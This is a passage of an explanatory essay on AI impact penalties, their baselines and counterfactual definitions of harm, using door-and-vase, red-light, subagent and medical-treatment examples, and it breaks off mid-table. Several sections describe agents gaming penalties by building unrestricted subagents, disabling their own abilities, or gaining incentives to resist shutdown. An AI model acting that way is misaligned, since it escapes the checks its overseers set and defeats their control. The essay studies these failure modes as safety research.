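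The example has no numbers, so suppose that reaching the store is worth 20, a broken vase adds 10 to the penalty, and closing the door subtracts 1 for the time and effort. The best plan is to go out and close the door, for a total of 19.

A stepwise agent with rollouts makes its first comparison when it opens the door. If it then does nothing, the wind will break the vase, which would have stayed whole with the door shut, so the agent receives a penalty of 10. Once outside, it makes the comparison again. The vase will now break whether the agent walks on or stands still, so walking on adds nothing to the penalty. Closing the door would lower the agent's score by 1 and wouldn't remove the penalty of 10.

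| What the agent does | Stepwise inaction | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Goes out and leaves the door open | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Goes out and closes the door | 20 − 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

The table counts only losses and, for simplicity, penalizes a broken vase once. In the inaction baseline, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so the agent using that baseline closes the door to keep the vase intact. The stepwise agent leaves the door open. If its penalty counts every change, not just losses, closing the door is even less attractive, because saving a vase that would otherwise have broken counts as a deviation of another 10 and brings the total to −1.

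Changing the penalty's weight $\beta$ doesn't help. The stepwise agent gets $20 - 10\beta$ for leaving the door open and $19 - 10\beta$ for closing it, so closing the door is always worse by 1. The agent therefore goes out and leaves the door open when $\beta$ is below 2, and doesn't go out at all when $\beta$ is above 2. No weight makes it go out and close the door, which would be harmless.

Forecasting with the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, solves the problem only if the forecast shows the agent closing the door, in which case the agent loses nothing by opening it. But once the agent is outside, it still loses 1 by closing the door and nothing by leaving it open. An agent that chooses the best action at each step will therefore leave it open. An accurate forecast will include this, so the agent still loses the 10. It would do better if it could commit, before leaving,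 to closing the door.

### The red light

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna (as Vika) on the forum LessWrong, gives a more serious example with the same structure. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of the car at a red light.

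With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is already the default outcome, so driving on adds no further penalty, though braking might well add some. Under the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop.

In the comments on the essay, Stuart Armstrong took the example to show that a penalty needs some information about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replied that a baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects. The deviation measure can then give the pedestrian more weight, because hitting a person removes many more options than startling a pigeon. This is a fair defence of choosing the baseline and the deviation measure separately, but it relies heavily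 on the deviation measure. These measures count the agent's own options, and Turner noted in the same discussion that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in them.

Braking undoes the agent's acceleration, and closing the door undoes opening it. Both are examples of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline was meant to eliminate. According to Vika, offsetting is desirable when the effect being undone was only a means to the task, and undesirable when it was the purpose of the task. Opening the front door is only a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase on the conveyor belt was the task itself.

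The stepwise baseline can't separate these cases because it treats everything the agent has already done as given. This creates a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. The starting-state baseline doesn't have this trade-off, but it leads to interference.

### Four attempts at a repair

Vika and her colleagues preferred to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task is still done. Two of Lindner and colleagues' objections are that the agent would have a new reason to resist shutdown and that the reward might outweigh other damage. Some arithmetic shows how hard both problems are to avoid.

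Suppose a rescued vase adds $x$ to the agent's penalty at every step, and the designer gives the agent a reward of $r$ for every step the vase stays whole. The agent will leave the vase alone only if $r$ is greater than $x$, but then it gains $r - x$ at every step for as long as it runs. If $r$ is 3, $x$ is 2 and 1,000 steps remain, the agent would lose 1,000 points by being shut down. Any reward large enough to stop the offsetting therefore gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, unless some other part of the penalty would take away more points for resisting than shutdown would.

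The door example shows that the reward can outweigh other damage. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 15 for every step it spends at the store before the store shuts at a fixed time, and closing the door delays the agent by one step. The agent would lose 15 by closing the door and save only 10, so it leaves the door open even under the inaction baseline.

For designers who can't write such a reward, Vika proposed restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. On the conveyor belt, the baseline restarts when the agent rescues the vase, so from then on the baseline includes the rescued vase. In the door example, the agent earns no reward until it reaches the store, so the door is still shut in the baseline while the agent stands outside, and the agent has a reason to close it. If the wind comes only after the agent has arrived, the penalty must use rollouts when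 the baseline restarts, or the new baseline will include the broken vase.

This hybrid works in both examples, but Vika notes that it requires rare rewards and no extra points for progress. If a designer adds 2 points for getting out of the house, the baseline restarts with the door open, and the agent no longer has a reason to close it. With a reward at every step, the hybrid becomes the stepwise baseline. This rules out the hybrid for many of the tasks Lindner and colleagues had in mind, in which rewards build up along the way.

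Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The vase is intact because the agent reached its goal of taking it off the belt, so the agent must leave it alone. The open door comes before the trip to the store and isn't a consequence of it, so the agent may close it. This rule matches the distinction between means and purpose quite well, but it requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings and a task with a definite goal, and Lindner and colleagues left other tasks as an open problem. The rule would also stop the agent from undoing harmful consequences of success.

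A commenter on Vika's essay, adamShimi, also suggested comparing the next state with the current one. At the red light, the pedestrian is alive now, so hitting them is a much bigger change than braking. The same comparison would lead the agent to close the door. Turner liked the idea but thought it would create a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since the agent is running now and shutdown would change that. The comparison would also bring back interference, because a diner who eats the sushi changes the current state.

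The stepwise baseline has a practical advantage over several of these alternatives because an agent can calculate it from the previous state alone. This is called the Markov property, and it suits standard learning methods. For the inaction baseline, the agent must also know how much time has passed since the start. Vika suggested comparing the current state with a random state from the inaction rollout, or calculating a single penalty at the start for the agent's whole plan. The single penalty requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

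### Doing nothing at the wheel

A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent at the wheel can spill coffee without penalty because the spill is compared with a crash. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with letting go of the wheel. The inaction baseline avoids the problem if the car was parked when the agent started, but not if the agent took over from a human on the highway.

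Comparing each step with doing nothing can heavily penalize steering for the same reason that it doesn't penalize spilling coffee. Suppose a crash counts as 100 and the agent needs 30 small corrections to get round a bend. If the penalty counts every change, each correction adds 100, because doing nothing at that step would lead to a crash, and the agent is penalized 3,000 for driving properly. If the penalty counts only losses, steering adds nothing, but the penalty also no longer discourages the agent from disabling its off switch.

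A better default for a car would be to follow the road, which is roughly what other drivers expect. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but point out that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. In the discussion of Krakovna's essay, Turner suggested training a simple policy that does what normally happens, then comparing each step with that policy instead of with inaction. The agent would then be penalized only for departing from ordinary driving, so the coffee would count. The door would still be a problem if the simple policy left doors open.

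### Surroundings in which everything matters

Lindner and colleagues raise another problem with both the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. Many real environments are chaotic, so tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A robot crossing a garden disturbs the air, and the weather some time later may differ from what it would have been. An agent that compares what happens with and without its action in enough detail will find that almost everything it does has an enormous effect.

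If the penalty's weight is high, such an agent does nothing. If the weight is low enough to let it act, the agent may also cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't separate harmful changes from chaotic ones. Improving the agent's predictions makes this worse, since it can foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues are less concerned when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have this effect, because the agent can do most jobs without them.

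A coarser description of the world could help by leaving out irrelevant details, but some chaotic effects, such as a change in which day it rains, are large enough to remain visible. Lindner and colleagues preferred Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. Crossing the garden may change whether it rains on a given Tuesday without changing how likely rain is, as far as anyone can tell beforehand. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned this idea into a working penalty.

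If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, both sides of the comparison have to be probabilities. Comparing a broken vase with a baseline in which it had a 90% chance of staying intact would blame the agent for the visitor's accident. Comparing risks avoids this, because the risk is 10% whether the agent acts or does nothing. The method is therefore promising for training an agent, but less useful for judging an act afterwards, when people want to know whether the agent broke this particular vase.

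### Paying to have fewer choices

In another comment on Vika's essay, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. An agent whose goals stay the same ordinarily has no reason to do that.

He illustrates the problem with a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button and is penalized according to how easily it could reach a red one. Suppose the ability to reach a button $n$ squares away is worth $0.9^n$. If the route to the blue button brings the robot from eight squares away from the red button to three, that ability rises from 0.43 to 0.73, and the robot is penalized for the rise of 0.30 even though it doesn't plan to press the red button. It would gain by first disabling its ability to turn towards the red button, if doing so lowered its score by less than 0.30.

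*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces this problem to deviation measures that depend on what the agent could do. It finds the same problem under the starting-state and inaction baselines, so the stepwise baseline isn't really the cause. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world, and not on the agent's abilities, would give the agent no such reason to restrict itself.

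Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the inconsistency appears only because the formal description of the world leaves out the restriction. If the description includes whether the robot can turn, the penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the state, and an agent maximizing it is consistent. Shah accepted that it was still undesirable for the reward to depend on whether the agent had restricted itself. His reply correctly explains the inconsistency, but it does not stop the robot from disabling its steering.

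Whether this matters in practice depends partly on who calculates the penalty. One reader of the follow-up pointed out that an outside system could calculate it as if the agent still had all its abilities, which would make the trick fail. But if that system took account of restrictions, the agent might be able to lower its penalty just by promising never to do anything that carries a high penalty.

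Some forms of self-restriction are useful. In the door example, the agent could fit a spring that closes the door automatically. In an inaction rollout, the door would then swing shut and the vase would survive, so opening the door would incur no penalty. If fitting the spring lowers the trip's value by 3, the trip is worth 17, compared with 10 for leaving the door open. A stepwise agent can therefore behave well if it can arrange everything in advance, but we can't rely on it to go back and clean up.

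### Building a second robot

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a more drastic way to escape the penalty. The robot has the parts to build another robot, called a subagent. Once the subagent is running, the original robot does nothing for the rest of the episode. In the simplest stepwise version, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the subagent can do anything without adding to the penalty.

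The only remaining penalty is for building the subagent, and the robot can avoid that too. It assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to wait for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the original robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its own abilities haven't changed and it receives no penalty.

Rollouts make this harder. If the rollout assumes that the original robot will follow some active policy, the robot can program the subagent to behave well whenever it sees the robot following that policy, and to act freely otherwise. The robot then frees the subagent by doing nothing. This trick fails with inaction rollouts, because the robot does nothing both in the rollout and in reality. The comparison works like an inaction baseline that starts when the robot creates the subagent.

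Even that baseline leaves a gap if the penalty measures the original robot's abilities. The subagent can walk past the red button, although the original robot would be penalized for going near it. The penalty therefore discourages only pressing the button, not becoming able to press it. Penalties for losing options work better, because the robot can't use an independent subagent to make up for abilities it has lost. For this reason, Armstrong considers the problem more serious for attainable utility than for relative reachability. In the extreme case, an agent builds an unrestricted copy of itself, which locks the original in a box and promises to obey orders that the original will never give.

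*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in the same series, considers penalties based on facts about the world, such as where objects are. With the inaction baseline, building a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid these penalties, because a moved object counts no matter who moved it. But building one lets the agent avoid them completely with the simple stepwise baseline.

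A commenter on that post replied that a stepwise penalty without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so its failure here is unsurprising. With rollouts, the designer could include goals that depend on the state of the world, and the agent would be penalized for creating a subagent that changed that state. Armstrong answered that the penalty for creating the subagent also has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job safely. The designer must set the penalty low enough to permit useful work, and creating one carefully programmed subagent might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing that work. The commenter acknowledged that a winding road would make a subagent more attractive. The original robot may be penalized each time it turns the wheel, and it can avoid these repeated penalties by letting another robot drive.

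### Stepwise comparisons since 2025

Researchers still use stepwise comparisons despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise baseline for an agent that must balance avoiding damage against helping someone. Its gridworlds are based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. The environment gives it no reward for sparing vats or rescuing people.

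Tong and colleagues added two terms to this reward. The first is a side-effect penalty based on randomly generated goals. The second, an empathy term, uses the agent's own experience to estimate how well off another agent is. When a vat with nobody inside stood on the shortest route, the penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from 3.8% to 99.5%.

Comparing each step with doing nothing gives the agent no reason to rescue a person who is already trapped in a vat, since that person will stay there if the agent does nothing. With the penalty but no empathy term, the agent left 99.7% of the vats whole and rescued the person only 0.3% of the time. With both terms, it rescued the person 99.8% of the time.

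It is less clear that the penalty prevented unnecessary damage during rescues. In the most complicated world, the agent took a detour so that it broke only the occupied vat. But adding the penalty to the empathy term didn't increase the average share of vats left whole, which was 56.1% without the penalty and 51.9% with it. The experiments also don't test the baseline's main weakness, because these worlds have no delayed effects like the wind in the house. A vat breaks as soon as the agent smashes it, and the trapped person never moves.

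*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, adapts Turner's penalty for agents built on language models. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple scoring rules, score each action $a$ that the agent might take in state $s$. The system compares these scores with the scores for a cautious baseline action $a_0$ in the same state, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else:

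$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|$$

Here $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty's weight to $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had made adversarial. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. Violation rates were close to the chosen targets in both cases.

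These are good results for a method that has to work without a simulator, but adjusting the weight can't make up for a bad baseline. In the door example, a broken vase would raise the weight until the agent stayed at home, because no weight makes it close the door. When the agent is driving, each crash would push it closer to not steering. The guarantee requires that sufficiently cautious behaviour be safe, so the designer has to choose a safe baseline action. The method allows this, since $a_0$ can be the action with the least known harm instead of the no-op.

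*RLVP* (July 2026), a paper on training agents with penalties that a program can verify, recommends penalizing agents only for what they do, never for what they omit. It also warns against training on a penalty alone. Agents trained that way learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful, and their success rate fell to zero in every run. Training therefore also needs an outcome reward to keep agents working while the penalty influences how they work.

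Taken literally, the rule about omissions would excuse an agent that leaves the door open, since failing to close it is an omission. But *RLVP* also recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for doing what is required, and found that agents learned to comply more slowly and less stably without the credit. A credit of more than 1 point for closing the door would change the stepwise agent's behaviour if its penalty counts only losses. However, the designer would have to know about the door in advance, which side-effect penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

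## Two medical treatments with the same survival rate

The side-effect penalties in the gridworld tests measure changes in an agent's options or surroundings. A doctor is concerned more narrowly with whether the treatment makes the patient worse off. Richens and colleagues based their definition of harm on that concern. Their opening example compares two treatments with the same survival rate, one of which seems more harmful.

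A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Richens and colleagues think doctors would favour treatment 1. They cite no survey. Their reason is that nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas some of the people who die after treatment 2 would have. To count those people, they assume that half of patients can recover on their own, 40% don't respond to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and that these traits occur independently of each other.

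| Out of 100 patients | Survive untreated | Survive treatment 1 | Survive treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who can recover on their own | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 30 who need treatment and respond to treatment 1 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| 20 who need treatment and don't respond to treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 50 | 80 | 80 |

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 10 people who would have recovered on their own, so its expected harm is 0.1 per patient.

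### The formula

The definition puts numbers on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, the view that an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues replace "without it" with a default action, which is the alternative that someone chooses as the comparison. If an agent takes action $a$ with a patient whose known circumstances are $x$, and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

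$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\big(0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to, and $U$ is how well off the patient is. The formula averages how much better off the patient would have been under the default, given everything known about what actually happened. Outcomes in which the patient would have been worse off count as zero. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, $b$.

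Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there is a 50% chance that they would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Before the treatment, the patient has a 20% chance of dying from it, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

Expected benefit and expected harm always add up in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a,x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x]$$

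Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. For both, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the increase in survival from 50% to 80%. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

To make an agent harm-averse, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight $\lambda$:

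$$V = U - \lambda h$$

The agent now needs more than $1+\lambda$ units of benefit to justify one unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive $\lambda$.

Harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 saves 90% of patients and kills 10%. Its expected harm is 0.05, so it scores $0.9 - 0.05\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 2 will choose treatment 1, although 10 more patients in every 100 will die. People who think a death is equally bad whatever causes it will see this choice as a mistake, but those who think doctors have a special duty not to kill may accept it, at least for some values of $\lambda$.

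### Making the other treatment the default

The harm values of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2 depend on comparing both with no treatment. Other defaults give very different values for the same patients under the same assumption of independent traits.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
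| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 harms the 16 patients in every 100 who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2. If treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms 16 different patients in every 100, 10 who would have recovered untreated and 6 whom treatment 1 would have cured. A harm-averse agent therefore prefers whichever treatment is the default, even though changing the default doesn't change the effects of either drug.

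One could try to avoid this choice by comparing each result with the best that any available action would have achieved for that patient. Richens and colleagues attribute this approach to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, and object that it makes treatment 1 harmful. In this example, each treatment would again have a harm of 0.16. When a drug fails where another would have worked, people usually call it less effective, not harmful, so the objection seems fair for medicines. The objection is weaker for a doctor who could have known which drug the patient needed.

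### Letting duty set the default

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, but they often base it on what the person has a duty to do. A doctor may be required to treat a patient, for example, while a passer-by is not. If the guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it causes an expected harm of 0.3. Once the patient has died, the expected harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have cured 60% of the people who die untreated.

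Richens and colleagues also use duty to answer the omission problem, an objection to the counterfactual comparative account. In one example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, so the account seems to imply that Alice harmed him, when she only failed to do him a favour. Richens and colleagues reply that Alice owes Bob nothing, so the default is that she keeps the clubs. Since she did keep them, Bob is no worse off than he would be under the default, and Alice didn't harm him.

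Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. She ought to hand them over, so handing them over becomes the default. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, keeping them does him a harm of 1. In both stories, Alice keeps the clubs and Bob ends up without them.

The reply works, but it requires settling what Alice owed Bob before calculating the harm. Using harm to explain why the clerk acted wrongly would then be circular. This matters less for designing an AI, since a designer can take duties from guidelines or contracts without explaining where they come from.

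However, what someone was supposed to do isn't always the right default. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2 to a patient, who then dies of the allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues had read the definition as setting the default to what the doctor was supposed to do, which would make the harm zero. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. Someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with no drug, while someone asking whether the doctor fell short wants a comparison with the guidelines. An AI that has to report a single figure for harm would need to know which question it is answering.

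### An assistant that manages an investment

Harm aversion and ordinary caution can lead to opposite choices. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

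An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the returns could spread. With a weight of 0.004 on the variance, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, because the original investment is still risky. The best multiple scores 62.5. Cancelling has no variance and scores 80, so the assistant cancels. No weight makes it choose the trade, even though the trade can only leave Alice better off than she would have been.

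A harm-averse assistant never cancels the trade. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice would often have earned more than $80. Letting the trade go ahead has no expected harm, because the market's fluctuations would have affected her anyway and the assistant isn't responsible for them.

This assistant isn't necessarily cautious, though. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158 but raises the expected return to $2,000, so the assistant does so unless $\lambda$ is above about 11.9. The default matters here too. If the default were to return Alice's $80, the trade would have an expected harm of about $27, because the market might leave her with less than $80, and a sufficiently harm-averse assistant would cancel it.

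### Why rewarding outcomes is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that no choice of reward lets a designer avoid these calculations in every environment. This includes rewards that count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1.

Their theorem concerns "factual objectives", which depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. An action is strictly harmful if some other action would be at least as good for the user on average and have less expected harm. For any factual objective, the way outcomes depend on actions can change so that the objective favours a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

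The theorem assumes that the user cares enough about outcomes that, for the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others. This excludes a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. The theorem also assumes a single decision and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

The proof uses pairs of worlds that produce the same data. Suppose that in one world the treatments work as described above, and in the other they swap roles, so that treatment 1 causes the allergic deaths. In both worlds, half of untreated patients survive and 80% survive with either treatment. Each treatment's value under a factual objective is therefore the same in both worlds, so an agent choosing between the treatments will rank them the same way. Whichever treatment it favours is strictly harmful in one of the two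 worlds.

The theorem proves that a bad shift exists, but not that one is likely. It also doesn't cover an agent that always takes the default action, which causes no harm by definition. The proof excludes this case by limiting the agent to other actions.

For any positive $\lambda$, maximizing $V$ never favours a strictly harmful action, because an option with at least as much utility and less harm always scores higher. But calculating $V$ requires a correct causal model of how the action and the patient's hidden traits produce the outcome. The two worlds in the proof have identical survival data, so a harm-averse agent that learned only from such data couldn't tell them apart either. The theorem is therefore a good argument that agents need causal knowledge, but it doesn't show how they could get it.

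### A slightly lower dose

Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used an existing statistical model, fitted to several randomized trials, that predicts how much the symptoms of people with schizoaffective disorder improve at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero.

The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. An even lower dose had 90% less expected harm than the 19.3 mg dose and only 2% less effect. As the dose nears 19.3 mg, the average improvement hardly changes but the differences between patients keep growing, so the last few milligrams add much more harm than benefit.

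However, the 90% is a share of a very small number. With the model's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why $\lambda$ has to be so large to change the dose at all. The calculation also assumes that any randomness in a patient's result that doesn't depend on the dose would have been the same without the drug, and so cancels out. That is reasonable, but no trial can check it, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it over the same weeks.

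### Three treatments that go round in a circle

The example with two treatments has only two outcomes, life and death. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use an example with six, ranked from worst to best. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't yet become active.

| Outcome | Rank | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
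|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 2 | | 1/2 | |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | | | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | | | 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor counts a patient as harmed if a new treatment gives a worse outcome than the old one, and adopts the new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. If patients' responses to no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics are independent, 58% do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and 58% do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who starts with no treatment would therefore switch to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though 69% of patients do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics.

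Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is a poor basis for decisions and that doctors should compare expected utilities. Each option then has a single score, so the ranking can't be circular, but the choice of utilities can produce any ranking of the three options. If the outcomes' ranks serve as utilities, all three options score 3.5. Other utilities that keep the same order of outcomes can put strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, or no treatment first and strong antibiotics last.

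The circle depends on two features of their rule. As Sawant and Stensrud point out, it counts how many patients do worse but ignores by how much, so going from a cure to resistant tuberculosis counts the same as a slightly milder loss. The rule also changes the default with every comparison. The formula from Richens and colleagues weights each harm by its size, and with a fixed default it gives each option one score. If the ranks serve as utilities and no treatment is the default, the expected harm is 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. A harm-averse agent therefore prefers no treatment, then weak antibiotics, then strong ones.

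Weighting harms by size prevents the circle even if the default changes every time. Suppose an agent replaces the current treatment only when the gain in expected utility is more than $\lambda$ times the expected harm. Every move then raises expected utility, so the agent can never return to a treatment it has replaced. If the rule allows a move from A to B and then from B to C, it also allows a direct move from A to C. The total gain is more than $\lambda$ times the two harms combined, and no patient can lose more by going directly from A to C than they lose in the two steps together.

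*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives a more general answer by letting utility depend on both what happened and everything that would have happened under each available decision. Preferences that maximize expected utility over these fuller descriptions satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. They can look inconsistent to someone who sees only the actual outcomes, because a preference between two outcomes may depend on which other options were available.

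These replies address the circle, but not an agent's bias toward its default. With no treatment as the default, an agent accepts the version of treatment 2 that saves 90% of patients if $\lambda$ is below 2. Once treatment 1 becomes the standard, and so the default, the expected harm of switching is 0.08, and $\lambda$ has to be below 1.25. An agent with $\lambda$ between 1.25 and 2 would therefore reject the same drug only because treatment 1 had become the standard.

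### What no trial can show

Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is harder to answer. Harm depends on how the same patient would have fared under two different actions, and nobody can observe both outcomes. A randomized trial shows how many people survive with each treatment, but not whether the people who died with one would have lived with the other.

The survival rates do set limits. If the default is no treatment, the probability that a patient dies under action $a$ but would have survived untreated satisfies

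$$P(Y_0 = 1,\ Y_a = 0) \le \min\big(P(Y_0 = 1),\ P(Y_a = 0)\big)$$

For both treatments, the right-hand side is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2, so the harm is at most 0.2. It could also be zero, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway. A trial would therefore show only that each treatment's harm is between 0 and 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about how the drugs work.

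*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that researchers can estimate the expected loss from a well-run experiment if and only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome that might have occurred. When outcomes are only survival (1) or death (0), benefit minus harm is $Y_a - Y_0$, which has that form. Harm alone is $Y_0(1 - Y_a)$, which multiplies two outcomes that nobody ever sees together. Researchers can therefore estimate a treatment's net effect, but if an agent gives harm extra weight, its score includes a quantity that the data don't determine.

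Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model should use the upper limit on harm in place of the harm itself. This guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its designer allowed, but it can also make the agent reject a harmless treatment. Both treatments now score $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$, while no treatment scores 0.5. If $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the agent treats nobody, and 30 more patients in every 100 die than if it had used treatment 1, which causes no harm.

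*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) recommends choosing the policy with the smallest possible loss compared with some alternative policy, and applies this to the decision of whether to insert a catheter into a patient's heart. The alternative policy is itself a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the recommendation. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and a doctor knows only the survival rates for one of the two treatments. Treating everyone then scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and treating nobody scores 0.5. If the baseline is treating nobody, treating everyone could lose 0.1, so the doctor should treat nobody. If the baseline is treating everyone, treating nobody could lose 0.3, so the doctor should treat everyone.

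If researchers could test patients for the allergy and for the ability to recover unaided, they could narrow the limits, because they would know much more about whom treatment 2 kills. In a simulation, a fixed random seed would let them measure the harm directly. Richens and colleagues point to neural networks that generate counterfactual images, such as a brain scan of a person with multiple sclerosis as it might look without the disease. These images may be useful, but nobody can check one against the scan the same person would have had.

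The problem also affects anyone who wants to know how much harm an AI expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI that acts on an internal causal model and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it trained. They prove that an observer who sees only its behaviour and the results can put limits on the harm it expects from a decision, but generally can't determine it exactly. An AI that prescribes treatment 2 might have a model in which the drug kills nobody who would have lived, or one in which it kills 20 such people in every 100. Its prescriptions and its patients' survival could be the same either way, so an observer would need some access to the model itself to tell which one it has.

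### Harm in a long course of treatment

Many medical decisions repeat, and the patient's condition changes between them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends harm aversion to this setting. At each step, the method subtracts from the outcome a penalty proportional to the harm rate, the probability that the patient would have done better with a reference action. The reference action can be a fixed treatment or the one an existing policy would prescribe.

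They estimate the harm rate by combining data with an assumed mathematical form for how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related. This form includes a correlation that the data can't reveal, so they repeat the analysis with different correlations to see how much the results change.

One test used 60 months of records for each of 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV. The drugs were grouped into four combinations, one of which served as the reference action throughout.

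| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as recorded in the data | 3.345 | 0.383 |
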